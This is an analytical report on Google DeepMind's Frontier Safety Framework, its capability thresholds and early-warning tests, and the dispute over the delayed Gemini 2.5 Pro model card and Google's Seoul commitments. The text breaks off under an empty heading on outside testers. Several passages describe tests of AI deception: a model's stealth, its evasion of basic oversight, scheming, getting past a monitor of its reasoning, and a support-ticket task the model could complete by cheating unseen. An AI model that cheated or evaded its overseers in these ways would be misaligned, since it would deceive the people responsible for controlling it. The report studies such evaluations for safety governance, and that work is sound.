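# Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework reports and the dispute over the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

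## How the framework sets thresholds and tests models against them

Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that builds the Gemini AI models, first published its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) in May 2024. The framework is a set of rules for assessing whether a new model could contribute to severe harm, such as a biological attack, and for deciding what to do if it could. Google applies these rules to its own models, so outsiders mostly depend on what the company publishes. They usually look at the model card, where the developer describes a model's design, performance, limits and safety tests.

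Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in spring 2025, three weeks before publishing a model card for it. That August, about 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google of breaking safety commitments it had signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Judging the accusation requires knowing how Google decides that a model is not yet dangerous and what it has promised to tell the public about that decision.

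### Capability levels

Several AI companies have frameworks of this type, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as resting on "if-then commitments". The developer decides in advance how it will respond if a model reaches a specified capability. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A CCL is a level of ability at which a model, without safeguards, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set one, Google traces the main foreseeable routes from a model to a severe harm and identifies the smallest set of abilities the model would need along the way.

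The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1 (2026), covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined domain for machine learning research and development (ML R&D) and misalignment. Misalignment here means a model working against the people who are supposed to control it. Version 3.1 also has a lower kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for harm that is significant but not severe. Several definitions depend on "uplift", which is how much more someone can do with a model's help than without it.

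| Domain | Threshold | What a model at this level does | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Uplift level 1 (CCL) | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| CBRN | Uplift (TCL) | Helps the same people enough to create a material risk of significant harm | None given |
| Cyber | Uplift level 1 (CCL) | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
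| Harmful manipulation | Level 1 (CCL, exploratory) | Shifts beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| ML R&D | Acceleration level 1 (CCL) | Has already sped up AI progress well beyond historical rates | 3 |
| ML R&D | Automation level 1 (CCL) | Can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | 4 |
| Misalignment | Stealth and situational awareness (TCL) | Understands its surroundings and evades basic oversight so well that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control | None given |

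The security levels follow a scale from RAND, an American research organization, for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Anyone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards.

None of these definitions includes a number of deaths or a sum of money. The closest Google DeepMind's safety researchers come to a general definition of severe harm is in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which refers to incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". Such broad wording leaves Google a lot of room to decide whether a given model has reached a threshold.

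### From risk scenario to release

Google's process in version 3.1 has five steps. In the first, risk identification, staff consider what models can do, how they tend to behave and what they have access to, and write specific scenarios in which a model could contribute to harm in each domain.

Google next carries out the inherent risk assessment, which measures how dangerous the model is before any safeguards. It commits to assessing a new frontier model against the thresholds before the model's first external deployment, or release to anyone outside Google. A footnote allows an exception for low-risk deployments, such as those to a few trusted testers, if the responsible part of the company finds that the risk would be acceptable even for a model that had reached a threshold. Updated versions of a model get the full assessment only if they bring meaningful new abilities or a material gain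 in performance, and Google DeepMind also believes the gain could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Google looks for such gains after rounds of post-training, the later training that shapes a model's behavior.

Google DeepMind tests models mainly with early warning evaluations, which estimate how close a model is to a CCL or TCL. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how these were run in practice. A team separate from the model's developers ran them and withheld the individual prompts so that nobody could train the model to pass.

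- For biology and chemistry, Google used multiple-choice questions and reasoned mainly from failure. A model that cannot answer them probably cannot help much with a weapon, while a model that can answer them has knowledge that is necessary for harm but not sufficient. Experts therefore also graded open-ended answers on biological, radiological and nuclear topics.
- The cyber tests were exercises in which the model had to break into a simulated server and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Google allowed 10 to 50 attempts at each and counted a single success as a solve. That is generous to the model, and rightly so, since a real attacker can also keep trying.
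- For ML R&D, Google used RE-Bench, a public set of research tasks that take a human expert several hours. The score is (y − y<sub>s</sub>) / (y<sub>r</sub> − y<sub>s</sub>), where y is the model's result, y<sub>s</sub> that of a poor starting solution and y<sub>r</sub> that of a good human-written one. Zero means no improvement on the start and one means parity with the human solution.
- The misalignment tests measured stealth and situational awareness separately. In one, the model handled customer support tickets and could resolve more of them by cheating, provided an overseer did not catch it.

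For each CCL, Google sets an alert threshold, an internal mark below the CCL meant to give warning before the next round of tests. Placing it takes judgment. On RE-Bench, Google set the threshold above human performance, reasoning that AI systems should catch up with people soonest on short, self-contained tasks. That argument is reasonable, but a more cautious company could have set the threshold at parity, and the same scores would then have triggered the alert earlier. For ML R&D, Google may also look at how much its own research has sped up. It more or less has to, because the acceleration CCL is met only after a speedup has happened.

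Mitigation is the third step. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google DeepMind estimates how far the model is from the CCL and draws up a response plan. Most plans involve security measures for the weights and deployment measures such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and verifying users. The plan may also change the alert threshold if the company judges that the risk is still acceptable and the CCL still distant. Some early thresholds will surely prove too cautious, but outsiders have little reason to trust a change made after a model has crossed one unless the company explains it.

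Google then assesses the residual risk, which is what remains once the safeguards are in place. It tests whether people can get around the safeguards, and considers the size of the deployment and the record of past misuse. A model at a CCL also needs a safety case, a structured and checkable argument that the risk has fallen to an acceptable level.

In the last step, Google decides whether to accept the risk. A model that has reached no threshold passes automatically, so the outcome depends mostly on the capability tests. Google can still release a model that has reached a misuse threshold if it finds the residual risk acceptable, and in judging this it may consider what other public models can already do. The reasoning is that one more release adds little danger if a rival's model is just as capable and has few safeguards.

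This argument has some merit, because holding back a model prevents little harm when an attacker can use an equivalent one instead. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) makes a related objection to frameworks across the industry, arguing that measuring each model against earlier AI systems can gradually normalize risks that nobody would have accepted at the outset. This objection applies only partly to Google's framework, which defines its misuse thresholds relative to a world without generative AI. A rival's release therefore cannot change whether a Gemini model has reached a threshold. Google compares the model with others afterwards, when it decides how to respond.

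### The safety buffer

Google does not run the full set of tests on every model it trains. If a tested model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that models built before the next tests will stay below the CCL, because the alert threshold is set some distance below it.

In version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power, model size, data and better algorithms, and after every three months of fine-tuning. The early warning tests were meant to trigger an alert before a model came within that distance of a CCL. Later versions contain no such figures, and Google's descriptions of the gap between alert thresholds and CCLs are hard to reconcile. *Gemini 2.5* puts the alert thresholds "significantly below" the CCLs, whereas the glossary of version 3.1 puts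 them "marginally earlier".

Suppose a single scale measured hacking ability from 0 to 100, with the alert threshold at 60 and the CCL at 80, leaving a buffer of 20 points.

```
0                        50   60        80   90   100
|------------------------A----+---------+----B----|
                            alert      CCL
```

Model A scores 50, below the alert threshold. If the next model scores 15 points higher, its score of 65 is past the alert threshold but short of the CCL, and Google has time to prepare. If the next model is instead model B, which scores 40 points higher, it passes the CCL before any earlier model has triggered the alert. The buffer works only if the largest gain between two rounds of tests is smaller than the distance from the alert threshold to the CCL. Google might still catch model B in tests before release, but the safeguards would not be ready, and its own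 staff might already have been using the model.

So the method needs fairly smooth progress. Shah and colleagues call this assumption "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities grow fairly predictably with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps. The assumption allows for a sudden gain if it is moderate in size, rare and confined to a narrow skill. They add that the margin has to be wider when gains are less predictable.

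Their evidence is decent. Large jumps are rare in the history of technology, and one study they cite predicted scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power to within 20 percentage points. Performance on individual tasks can change more abruptly, but in the literature they found only a few cases of a model going from chance level to above 90% in one step, among them GPT-3 on a set of math word problems and GPT-4 on a task chosen to trip up language models. Both jumps came with a roughly tenfold or greater increase in computing power, which is larger than the sixfold interval in version 1.0, although nobody knows where within that increase they happened. The researchers also concede that outsiders might find a new way to get more out of a released model, giving users abilities that no one had tested.

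Shah and colleagues assume that progress is smooth relative to inputs, but explicitly not relative to calendar time, because AI that does AI research could speed up progress. Even if they are right, tests run every few months could miss a great deal. Version 1.0 addressed this by tying tests to effective compute. In version 3.1, Google says only that it may test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress makes the buffer too thin.

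### What changed from version to version

Version 1.0 covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning R&D. The second version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) of 4 February, dropped autonomy as a separate domain and added deceptive alignment, the risk of an AI system deliberately undermining human control. It also widened biosecurity to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. In the accompanying announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind stressed two other changes. The framework now recommends a security level for every misuse critical capability level (CCL), and a model that reaches one of these CCLs becomes generally available only after a corporate body has approved its safety case.

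Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), dated 22 September, added harmful manipulation and a fuller account of risk assessment. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that it also extended safety case reviews for advanced ML R&D capabilities to large-scale use inside Google. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, added the TCLs and set security level 2+ for the misuse CCLs, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google also reworded the CBRN and cyber thresholds across these versions.

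Version 3.1 keeps the first deceptive alignment CCL of version 2.0 almost word for word, as its stealth and situational awareness TCL. Google thus moved the ability to undermine human control from the "critical" tier to the "tracked" one, but it also attached conditions for release. Version 3.0 had called the misalignment levels illustrative and attached no such conditions. Version 2.0's second, higher level, for models that could get past a monitor reading their reasoning, has no direct counterpart in version 3.1.

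Google has also softened its language about pausing. In version 1.0, the company wrote that if a model reached the warning mark before safeguards were ready, it "would put on hold" deployment or development, or take extra measures such as more precise tests. In version 2.0, a response plan "may involve" such a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 have no equivalent sentence, though both still require internal approval before Google releases a model that has reached a CCL.

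### Who makes the decision

The framework has become less specific about who approves a response plan. Version 2.0 listed Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples of approving bodies. Version 3.1 refers only to "the appropriate governance function", and its new governance section is a single short paragraph.

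A researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), writing in a personal capacity, noted this in a post titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The researcher thinks the update is an improvement overall and particularly likes the TCLs, because they prompt action before a risk becomes severe. But the governance section does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Outside experts are involved only "as needed", and the section does not explain when that is, what role they would have or what information they would get. The researcher contrasts this with Anthropic, a rival developer that has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. The post also asks Google to explain the difference between significant and severe CBRN harm, since only this distinguishes the CBRN TCL from the CCL.

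The text of version 3.1 supports these criticisms, and outside reviewers found the same lack of clarity in a real case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models were not yet capable of scheming, meaning covertly pursuing their own goals. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the argument in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as research.

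The iXBT news item *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), published on the Russian technology site, reported that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks would transfer in September 2026 from DeepMind to the Google division that handles public policy and government relations. The move could give them some distance from the model's developers, but it could also bring them closer to the people who manage Google's image. It is unclear from the report who has the final say over a release.

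### What Google promises to disclose

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind wrote that it was "exploring internal policies" on alerting relevant bodies when, for example, a model reached a warning threshold, but it did not promise to disclose anything.

Version 2.0 introduced the first real disclosure clause, which has barely changed since. If Google concludes that a model has reached a CCL and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it aims to share information with the appropriate government authorities where this would help safety. Subject to confidentiality, this may include facts about the model, test results and mitigation plans. Google may also consider telling other outside organizations.

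The conditions are narrow enough to exclude a model that has only crossed an alert threshold and a model at a CCL whose risk Google considers mitigated. Google DeepMind did not extend the clause to TCLs when it introduced them in version 3.1. Even where the clause applies, Google says only that it will "aim to" inform the authorities, and it sets no deadline for doing so.

No version of the framework promises a public report or sets a deadline for one. The later versions set only one fixed interval, which applies to the framework itself. Google DeepMind committed in version 3.0 to updating it at least once a year, and in version 3.1 changed this to a yearly review.

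Google now publishes more than the framework requires. On its website, Google DeepMind directs readers to safety reports for full results and to model cards for summaries, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has separate CCL and TCL assessments for CBRN. A model card that arrives three weeks after the model, or that leaves out the CCL results, doesn't break a disclosure clause in any of the framework's four versions. If Google broke a promise about public reporting in 2025, it must have made that promise elsewhere, such as in Seoul.

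## What Google published about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and when

Whether Google broke a promise about Gemini 2.5 Pro depends partly on dates. The dates are easy to confuse because the company released several versions of the model in spring 2025 and rewrote the model card during that time.

| Date (2025) | Days since release | What Google released or published | Results against the CCLs |
|---|---|---|---|
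| 25 March | 0 | "Experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro, for developers and paying subscribers | None |
| 29 March | 4 | The same model, for all users of the Gemini app | None |
| 16 April | 22 | First model card | None |
| 28 April | 34 | Expanded card of 17 pages | All four domains |
| 9 May | 45 | Revised card, which also covers a new preview version of 6 May | All four domains, some figures changed |
| 17 June | 84 | Final version of the model, and a technical report | All four domains, newer figures |

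The 28 April date is the least certain. The 9 May card gives only its own date, but Google noted there that it had corrected some earlier CCL figures, so a version with CCL results must have appeared before 9 May.

### A release without a card

Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, announced the model in *Gemini 2.5: Our most intelligent AI model*. He described it as an experimental version that led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". At first, people could use it only through Google AI Studio, a site for developers, or with a paid subscription to the Gemini app. Four days later Google opened it to everyone, explaining in a post that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap" (Android Authority, 2025).

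Criticism began that week. A writer at Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and noted that the announcement did not contain the word "safety". The writer conceded that OpenAI had also released a product without a card that year, but said Gemini 2.5 Pro was a more significant model. The main complaint was that when companies regulate themselves, outsiders can rely only on published documents. Without a card, nobody outside Google could tell whether it had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

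On 2 April, a Google spokesperson said that the company had carried out "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before the release and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) published the statement a week later in Fortune, in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, who led product management for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no model card yet because the release was experimental. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, says Google has a general policy of publishing technical reports only for models that it considers past the experimental stage.

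The policy would make sense for a small trial, but by 3 April anyone with the Gemini app could use the model. The label also had little to do with the model itself, which Google had not changed by the time it published the first card. Google titled that card "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", but it had run the benchmarks on the experimental version of 25 March, and in May it confirmed that the two names referred to the same model. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would accept a car or plane whose maker planned to look into safety after launch.

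### The first card

The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, mostly describes the model and gives a table of benchmark scores. The model scored 84.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It scored 63.8% on a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 70.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The safety results are five numbers from automated tests, each comparing the model with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. Violations of Google's content rules fell by 3.6 percentage points for text, 2.1 for text in multiple languages and 4.2 for questions about images. The tone of the model's refusals improved by 5.7 points, and its ability to follow instructions while remaining safe improved by 12.6. Google gave no underlying rates, so readers could not tell how often either model broke the rules. When Google retested the same March model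 with revised evaluations for the May card, the improvement for text grew from 3.6 to 7.0 points, while the gain in following instructions shrank from 12.6 to 4.3.

Tests like these cover everyday harms such as hate speech and dangerous advice. They provide almost no evidence about whether a model could help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. The CCLs are meant to address those risks, and the first card has no results on them. Google listed the model's main safety limitations as refusing too often and sounding "preachy". It said a separate report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

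Gülen reported on 18 April that experts had said the card did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. A copy of the card saved the next day does mention it. That copy lists framework evaluations among Google's tests and links to the framework, but gives no findings. Either the critics overlooked the mention or Google added it within three days without changing the date on the cover. The substance of the complaint is the same either way, because outsiders cannot assess a test without its result.

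The best-known critic was Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that he called the documentation "meager" and saw it as part of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". Bankston thought that Google might not have finished its safety testing even by mid-April, or that it might have finished but decided to hold back the results until the full release. He also worried about Google's plan to publish a full safety report only "once per model family", because versions later adapted for a purpose such as cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original.

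Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told reporters that the report was so thin and so late that it was impossible to verify whether Google was keeping its public commitments. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, said Google had last published results of dangerous capability tests in June 2024, for a model announced that February. If so, Google had not published such results for Gemini 2.0 either.

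Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate", and said that it would publish a more detailed technical report when the final version became fully available. Doshi (2025) announced in *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models* on 17 June that Gemini 2.5 Pro was generally available, and the technical report has the same date. The final model was identical to a preview that Google had released on 5 June, according to its post for developers, *Gemini 2.5: Updates to our family of thinking models*.

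### Results in the four domains

The 9 May revision of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) includes the Frontier Safety Framework results that the first card lacked. Google assessed the model released in March against the critical capability levels (CCLs) in version 2.0 of the framework, which was then in force, and concluded that the model had reached none of them.

| Domain | Main result | Google's judgment |
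|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Detailed technical knowledge, but no consistent or complete help with the hardest steps | Not reached |
| Cyber autonomy | 75 of 76 easy, 10 of 13 medium and 1 of 13 hard hacking challenges solved | Not reached |
| Cyber uplift | 6 of 8 easy, 11 of 28 medium and 4 of 12 hard challenges solved on a new benchmark | Not reached, but alert threshold crossed |
| ML R&D | Average score of 0.73 on RE-Bench | Autonomy not reached; uplift "likely" not reached |
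| Deceptive alignment | 2 of 5 stealth and 2 of 11 situational awareness challenges solved | Not reached |

The CBRN judgment relies most on opinion. To reach this CCL, a model had to substantially increase the ability of someone with few resources to cause mass casualties. Google's experts found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could lower barriers at several stages and gave somewhat more help than a web search, but did not reliably get a user through the "key bottleneck stages". Google added that people could already get much of the same material from Gemini 2.0. That comparison is reassuring only if Gemini 2.0 was well below the CCL, because the CCL is defined by uplift over having no generative AI at all. On chemistry, Google had only multiple-choice results of its own and left open-ended testing to outside groups.

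The ML R&D figures are harder to reconcile. In its results table, Google gave an average RE-Bench score of 0.73, where 1 matches a good human-written solution, but in the text it described the model as achieving "roughly 10-30% of human expert performance". Google recalculated the score for the May revision using the method of METR, which created the benchmark, and probably left the older sentence in place.

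Google initially cited the model's "poor median performance" compared with experts as its reason for thinking that the uplift CCL was out of reach. In the June technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, Google stated that the model's best runs on RE-Bench scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written solutions. The scores no longer looked poor, and Google gave a different reason for concluding that the model had not reached the CCL: the score was below an alert threshold that Google had set above human performance. The conclusion may well be right, since RE-Bench covers only a small part of AI research.

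### The cyber alert

Version 2.0 had two cyber CCLs. Autonomy Level 1 covered models that could drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organizations, for instance by automating them. Cyber Uplift Level 1, where the alert occurred, covered models that help people carry out high-impact attacks, such as stealing sensitive data from a well-defended organization or disrupting critical national infrastructure. A model reached this level if its help cut the overall cost or resources needed for such attacks by "an order of magnitude or more", compared with the AI tools of 2024.

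An order of magnitude is a large reduction in cost. If an attack cost $1 million with 2024 tools, a model would have to bring that down to $100,000. Even if the model did part of the work for free, that part would have to make up at least 90% of the original cost.

Google could not tell from its older hacking challenges whether a model was near this level, because a model might fail them and still speed up human attackers in phases of an attack that the challenges did not cover. Google therefore built a new benchmark from an outside vendor's challenges, covering four skills: reconnaissance, developing hacking tools, using existing tools, and staying hidden. Easy challenges are at the level of a college student, medium ones a graduate student, and hard ones an experienced professional. Google said in the card that the benchmark had 50 challenges, but the scores add up to 48, the number it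 also gave in June.

| Version of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental, 25 March | 6/8 | 11/28 | 4/12 | 21/48 |
| Preview, 6 May | 5/8 | 13/28 | 4/12 | 22/48 |
| June technical report | 7/8 | 14/28 | 6/12 | 27/48 |

The March model's scores crossed the alert threshold. Google wrote that it was "possible that subsequent revisions in the next few months" could reach the CCL, and that it was putting a response plan in place. The plan involved testing models more often and speeding up work on mitigations, which Google did not describe.

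Google argued that the model remained below the CCL because it still failed most of the hard challenges, which were the closest to real attacks. This argument has some merit because the CCL requires a tenfold saving. If the hard tasks account for more than a tenth of the cost of an attack and the model doesn't help with them, it cannot reach the CCL, however good it is at the other tasks. But a model that fails a task alone may still save a skilled person a lot of time on it, and the benchmark did not measure that. Google published no estimate of how much money or labor the model would save an attacker, although the CCL is defined by that saving.

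By June the model was solving half of the hard challenges, which Google called "surprisingly high aptitude". Some of the increase may come from extra attempts, since Google allowed 30 to 50 tries per challenge in June and gave no number in May. Google again concluded that the model had not reached the CCL, but now said it struggled with "many" of the hard challenges rather than "most". Google has not published the score that would have led it to conclude that the model had reached the CCL.

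### When Google ran the tests

In the May model card, Google wrote that testing Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 would probably stay below the critical capability levels (CCLs). It then presented results for Gemini 2.5 Pro but didn't state when it had obtained them.

Google most likely released the model in March based on the Gemini 2.0 results and the safety buffer, and finished the CCL tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro afterwards. It used the same reasoning for the 6 May preview, repeating only some of the cyber tests and otherwise relying on the March model having stayed below the alert thresholds. Late testing would also explain why the first card had no CCL results, and why the spokesperson's statement of 2 April mentioned development and assurance evaluations but not framework tests. The statement is weak evidence, though, because Google's technical report puts framework tests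 and assurance evaluations under one heading, and the spokesperson may have meant both.

The first card is evidence against late testing. In it, Google wrote that it had held "a range of evaluations and red teaming activities" before release, and it included the framework evaluations in the list that followed. In the May version, Google dropped the words "prior to release" and moved the framework tests from the list into a separate sentence. This could be a correction or ordinary editing of a card that now covered two versions of the model. Late testing is therefore still an inference, though a fairly strong one. Google could settle the question by publishing the test dates.

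Relying on Gemini 2.0's results would not in itself have departed from Google's method, since the buffer exists so that the company can skip some tests. But Google also says that it tests again when it sees an exceptional jump in capability, and in the technical report it said it ran the full set of tests because Gemini 2.5 Pro had improved markedly "across the board". Results from the previous model are least useful after a jump like that. Google had also revised its deceptive alignment tests so much that it considered the two models' scores incomparable. It did not specify whether its confidence about cyber uplift came from the new benchmark or from the older challenges, which it acknowledged could not rule out that CCL.

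The buffer worked as intended in one sense. Gemini 2.0 had presumably stayed below the cyber alert threshold, and Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed it without, in Google's judgment, reaching the CCL. But if Google ran the cyber tests after 25 March, the warning came when the public already had the model. Google thought the next few revisions might reach the CCL, which left a few months at most to prepare.

### What outsiders could not check

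Outside researchers could check some of what Google reported by running the same tests on the model. RE-Bench is public, and Google had released its own medium-difficulty hacking challenges and its stealth and situational awareness tests. Google withheld the biological and nuclear questions, which is easy to defend.

Google published the cyber scores but not the score that triggers an alert, so nobody outside the company could tell how far the March model had passed the alert threshold or how far it remained from the CCL. Publishing the threshold would hardly help an attacker, but it would make it obvious if Google later changed it.

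The outside testers' findings were almost as hard to assess. In the May card, Google said that third parties had tested for CBRN risks but reported only its own results. In June, it briefly summarized the outside work. One group found the model about as capable of scheming as other models it had evaluated. Others found that the model had markedly better cyber skills than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and that its chemical and biological answers were often accurate but too general to enable an attacker. Google paid the groups for their time but did not name them or publish their reports. MIT's AI Agent Index records that Google also refers to outside raters for the Gemini app without identifying them.

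These groups tested the 6 May preview, so their findings came too late to inform the March release, and they did not test the final version that Google made generally available in June. They designed their own tests and wrote their own reports, but Google's staff rated the severity of the findings and noted whether any crossed a CCL.

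## The parliamentarians' letter and whether Google broke its Seoul commitments

On 29 August 2025, ten weeks after Google published its technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, PauseAI UK released an open letter accusing the company of breaking the commitments it had signed in Seoul. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, addressed the letter to Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind.

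TIME, which saw the letter before publication, reported 60 signatories. The online version of PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) has 63: 14 MPs, 20 peers, two bishops, 10 members of the Scottish Parliament, 7 of the Welsh Senedd and 10 of the Northern Ireland Assembly. They come from more than ten parties and include Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, a campaigner for digital rights. PauseAI volunteers had emailed their own MPs to ask them to sign. The letter shows cross-party concern, but it isn't the finding of a parliamentary inquiry.

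The signatories asked Google DeepMind to do three things:

1. Define "deployment" so that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it.
2. Publish a specific timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models.
3. State, for each release, which government agencies and outside groups are testing the model, and exactly when.

The parliamentarians complained that no safety report had accompanied the model on 25 March and that "only a minimal 'model card'" had appeared a month later. They left out the much longer card of 28 April, which had been public for four months by the time the letter came out. PauseAI knew about the longer card, because its background document, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, mentions both the update and the later technical reports. The omission makes Google's record look worse than it was, but it doesn't affect the complaint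 about outside testers, because Google had still not named any.

### What Google signed

The Seoul summit took place on 21 and 22 May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). TIME and Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025) both misdate it to February 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day. The commitments are voluntary, and nobody enforces them.

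AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a full copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents, has eight numbered paragraphs, four of which are relevant here.

- **Paragraph I:** Companies will assess the risks of their frontier models, "including before deploying that model or system". They should also consider internal and external test results "as appropriate", for example from independent evaluators or their home governments.
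- **Paragraph II:** Companies will set thresholds for intolerable risk and assess whether a model has breached them, including how close it is.
- **Paragraph VII:** Companies will provide "public transparency on the implementation" of the first six paragraphs. They may hold back information that would increase risk, or sensitive commercial information if the harm of revealing it would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments, again "as appropriate".
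- **Paragraph VIII:** Companies will explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their safety frameworks and their adherence to those frameworks.

TIME and Nolan also write that the signatories promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments. The phrase appears only in the preamble to the commitments, where companies affirm that they will follow a list of current best practices. One of these is to publicly report a model's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. The list does not include publishing risk assessments, so any duty to publish them has to come from paragraph VII, which is vaguer and has exceptions.

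The repeated "as appropriate" leaves companies a lot of discretion. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) starts from paragraphs I and VII, which broadly leave the question in its title open.

### The "experimental" label

Tulsee Doshi, who had said the card was missing because the model was experimental, described experimental releases as a limited way to collect feedback before the full launch. But by then the model was open to all users of the Gemini app, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME.

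The Seoul text does not define deployment and has no exemption for experiments. It applies to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and Google had announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks. The letter's signatories were right that Google had deployed a frontier model in any ordinary sense of the word, although labelling it experimental did not itself break a commitment. Google therefore had the same obligations to the public as for any other frontier release.

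The rollout of Gemini 2.5 Pro is also hard to reconcile with Google's own description of how it deploys models. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published on 18 April, called gradual deployment "a critical risk mitigation" and described starting with internal testing, moving to trusted testers outside the company, and then opening a model to a small part of its user base. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from developers and paying subscribers to everyone in four days.

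### Testing before release

Paragraph I requires an assessment before deployment, but doesn't specify which tests a company must run or whether it must test the finished model. Google says it carried out development and assurance evaluations before 25 March. According to its G7 report, an internal council reviews the assurance results, and its decisions inform releases. This process is a risk assessment of some kind, so the evidence doesn't show that Google breached the paragraph's wording.

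Google probably breached the purpose of paragraph I, which is to find problems such as the cyber alert before the public has the model. It seems likely that Google finished its CCL tests only after the release, which would have defeated much of that purpose, but this can't be confirmed without the test dates. Google could argue that relying on Gemini 2.0's results was itself a form of assessment, though it was a poor one after such a jump in ability.

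There is no public evidence that anyone outside Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for severe risks before its March release. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, but Google said it did so only after the release. Testing at that stage can help improve later versions, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release the first one.

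Late access probably doesn't breach the wording of paragraph I either. Companies only have to consider external results "as appropriate", and a company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States, even though DeepMind is based in London. But, as Nolan and Kahn reported, Google had given UK AISI earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate, so it evidently considered such testing useful.

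### The missing deadline

The Seoul commitments set no deadline for publishing a report on a model. Their only deadline was for the safety frameworks, which companies had to publish before the next summit, held in France in February 2025, and Google met it. The three-week wait for a card and the 34-day wait for CCL results therefore don't violate the wording of the commitments.

Google could also argue from the text that publishing a framework is enough, with no need to report on each model. The promise in the government's press release is transparency about companies' "approaches to frontier AI safety", and the heading above paragraphs VII and VIII has similar wording. But paragraph VII covers the implementation of paragraph II, under which companies check whether a model has breached a threshold, and it's hard to be transparent about those checks without ever giving the results.

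When a company promises transparency about a model's risks, most people will assume that the information will be available by the time they can use the model. It is much less useful afterwards. Google did not say in 2024 that it might publish a month or two late, and in April 2025 it offered only words like "forthcoming". Google failed to fulfil the purpose of paragraph VII during those first weeks, though the longer model card of 28 April corrected most of that failure.

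There is a reasonable case against requiring reports on release day. *Attaching requirements to model releases*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, predicts that companies will press safety staff to rush the work and do it badly. It also notes that a requirement triggered by public release can come too late, because a model may already pose risks while only the developer's staff are using it. Both points support a different deadline, such as a fixed number of weeks after release or a round of tests every few months, rather than no deadline. The signatories' second demand was compatible with this, since they asked for a specific timeline, not same-day publication.

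### The outside testers

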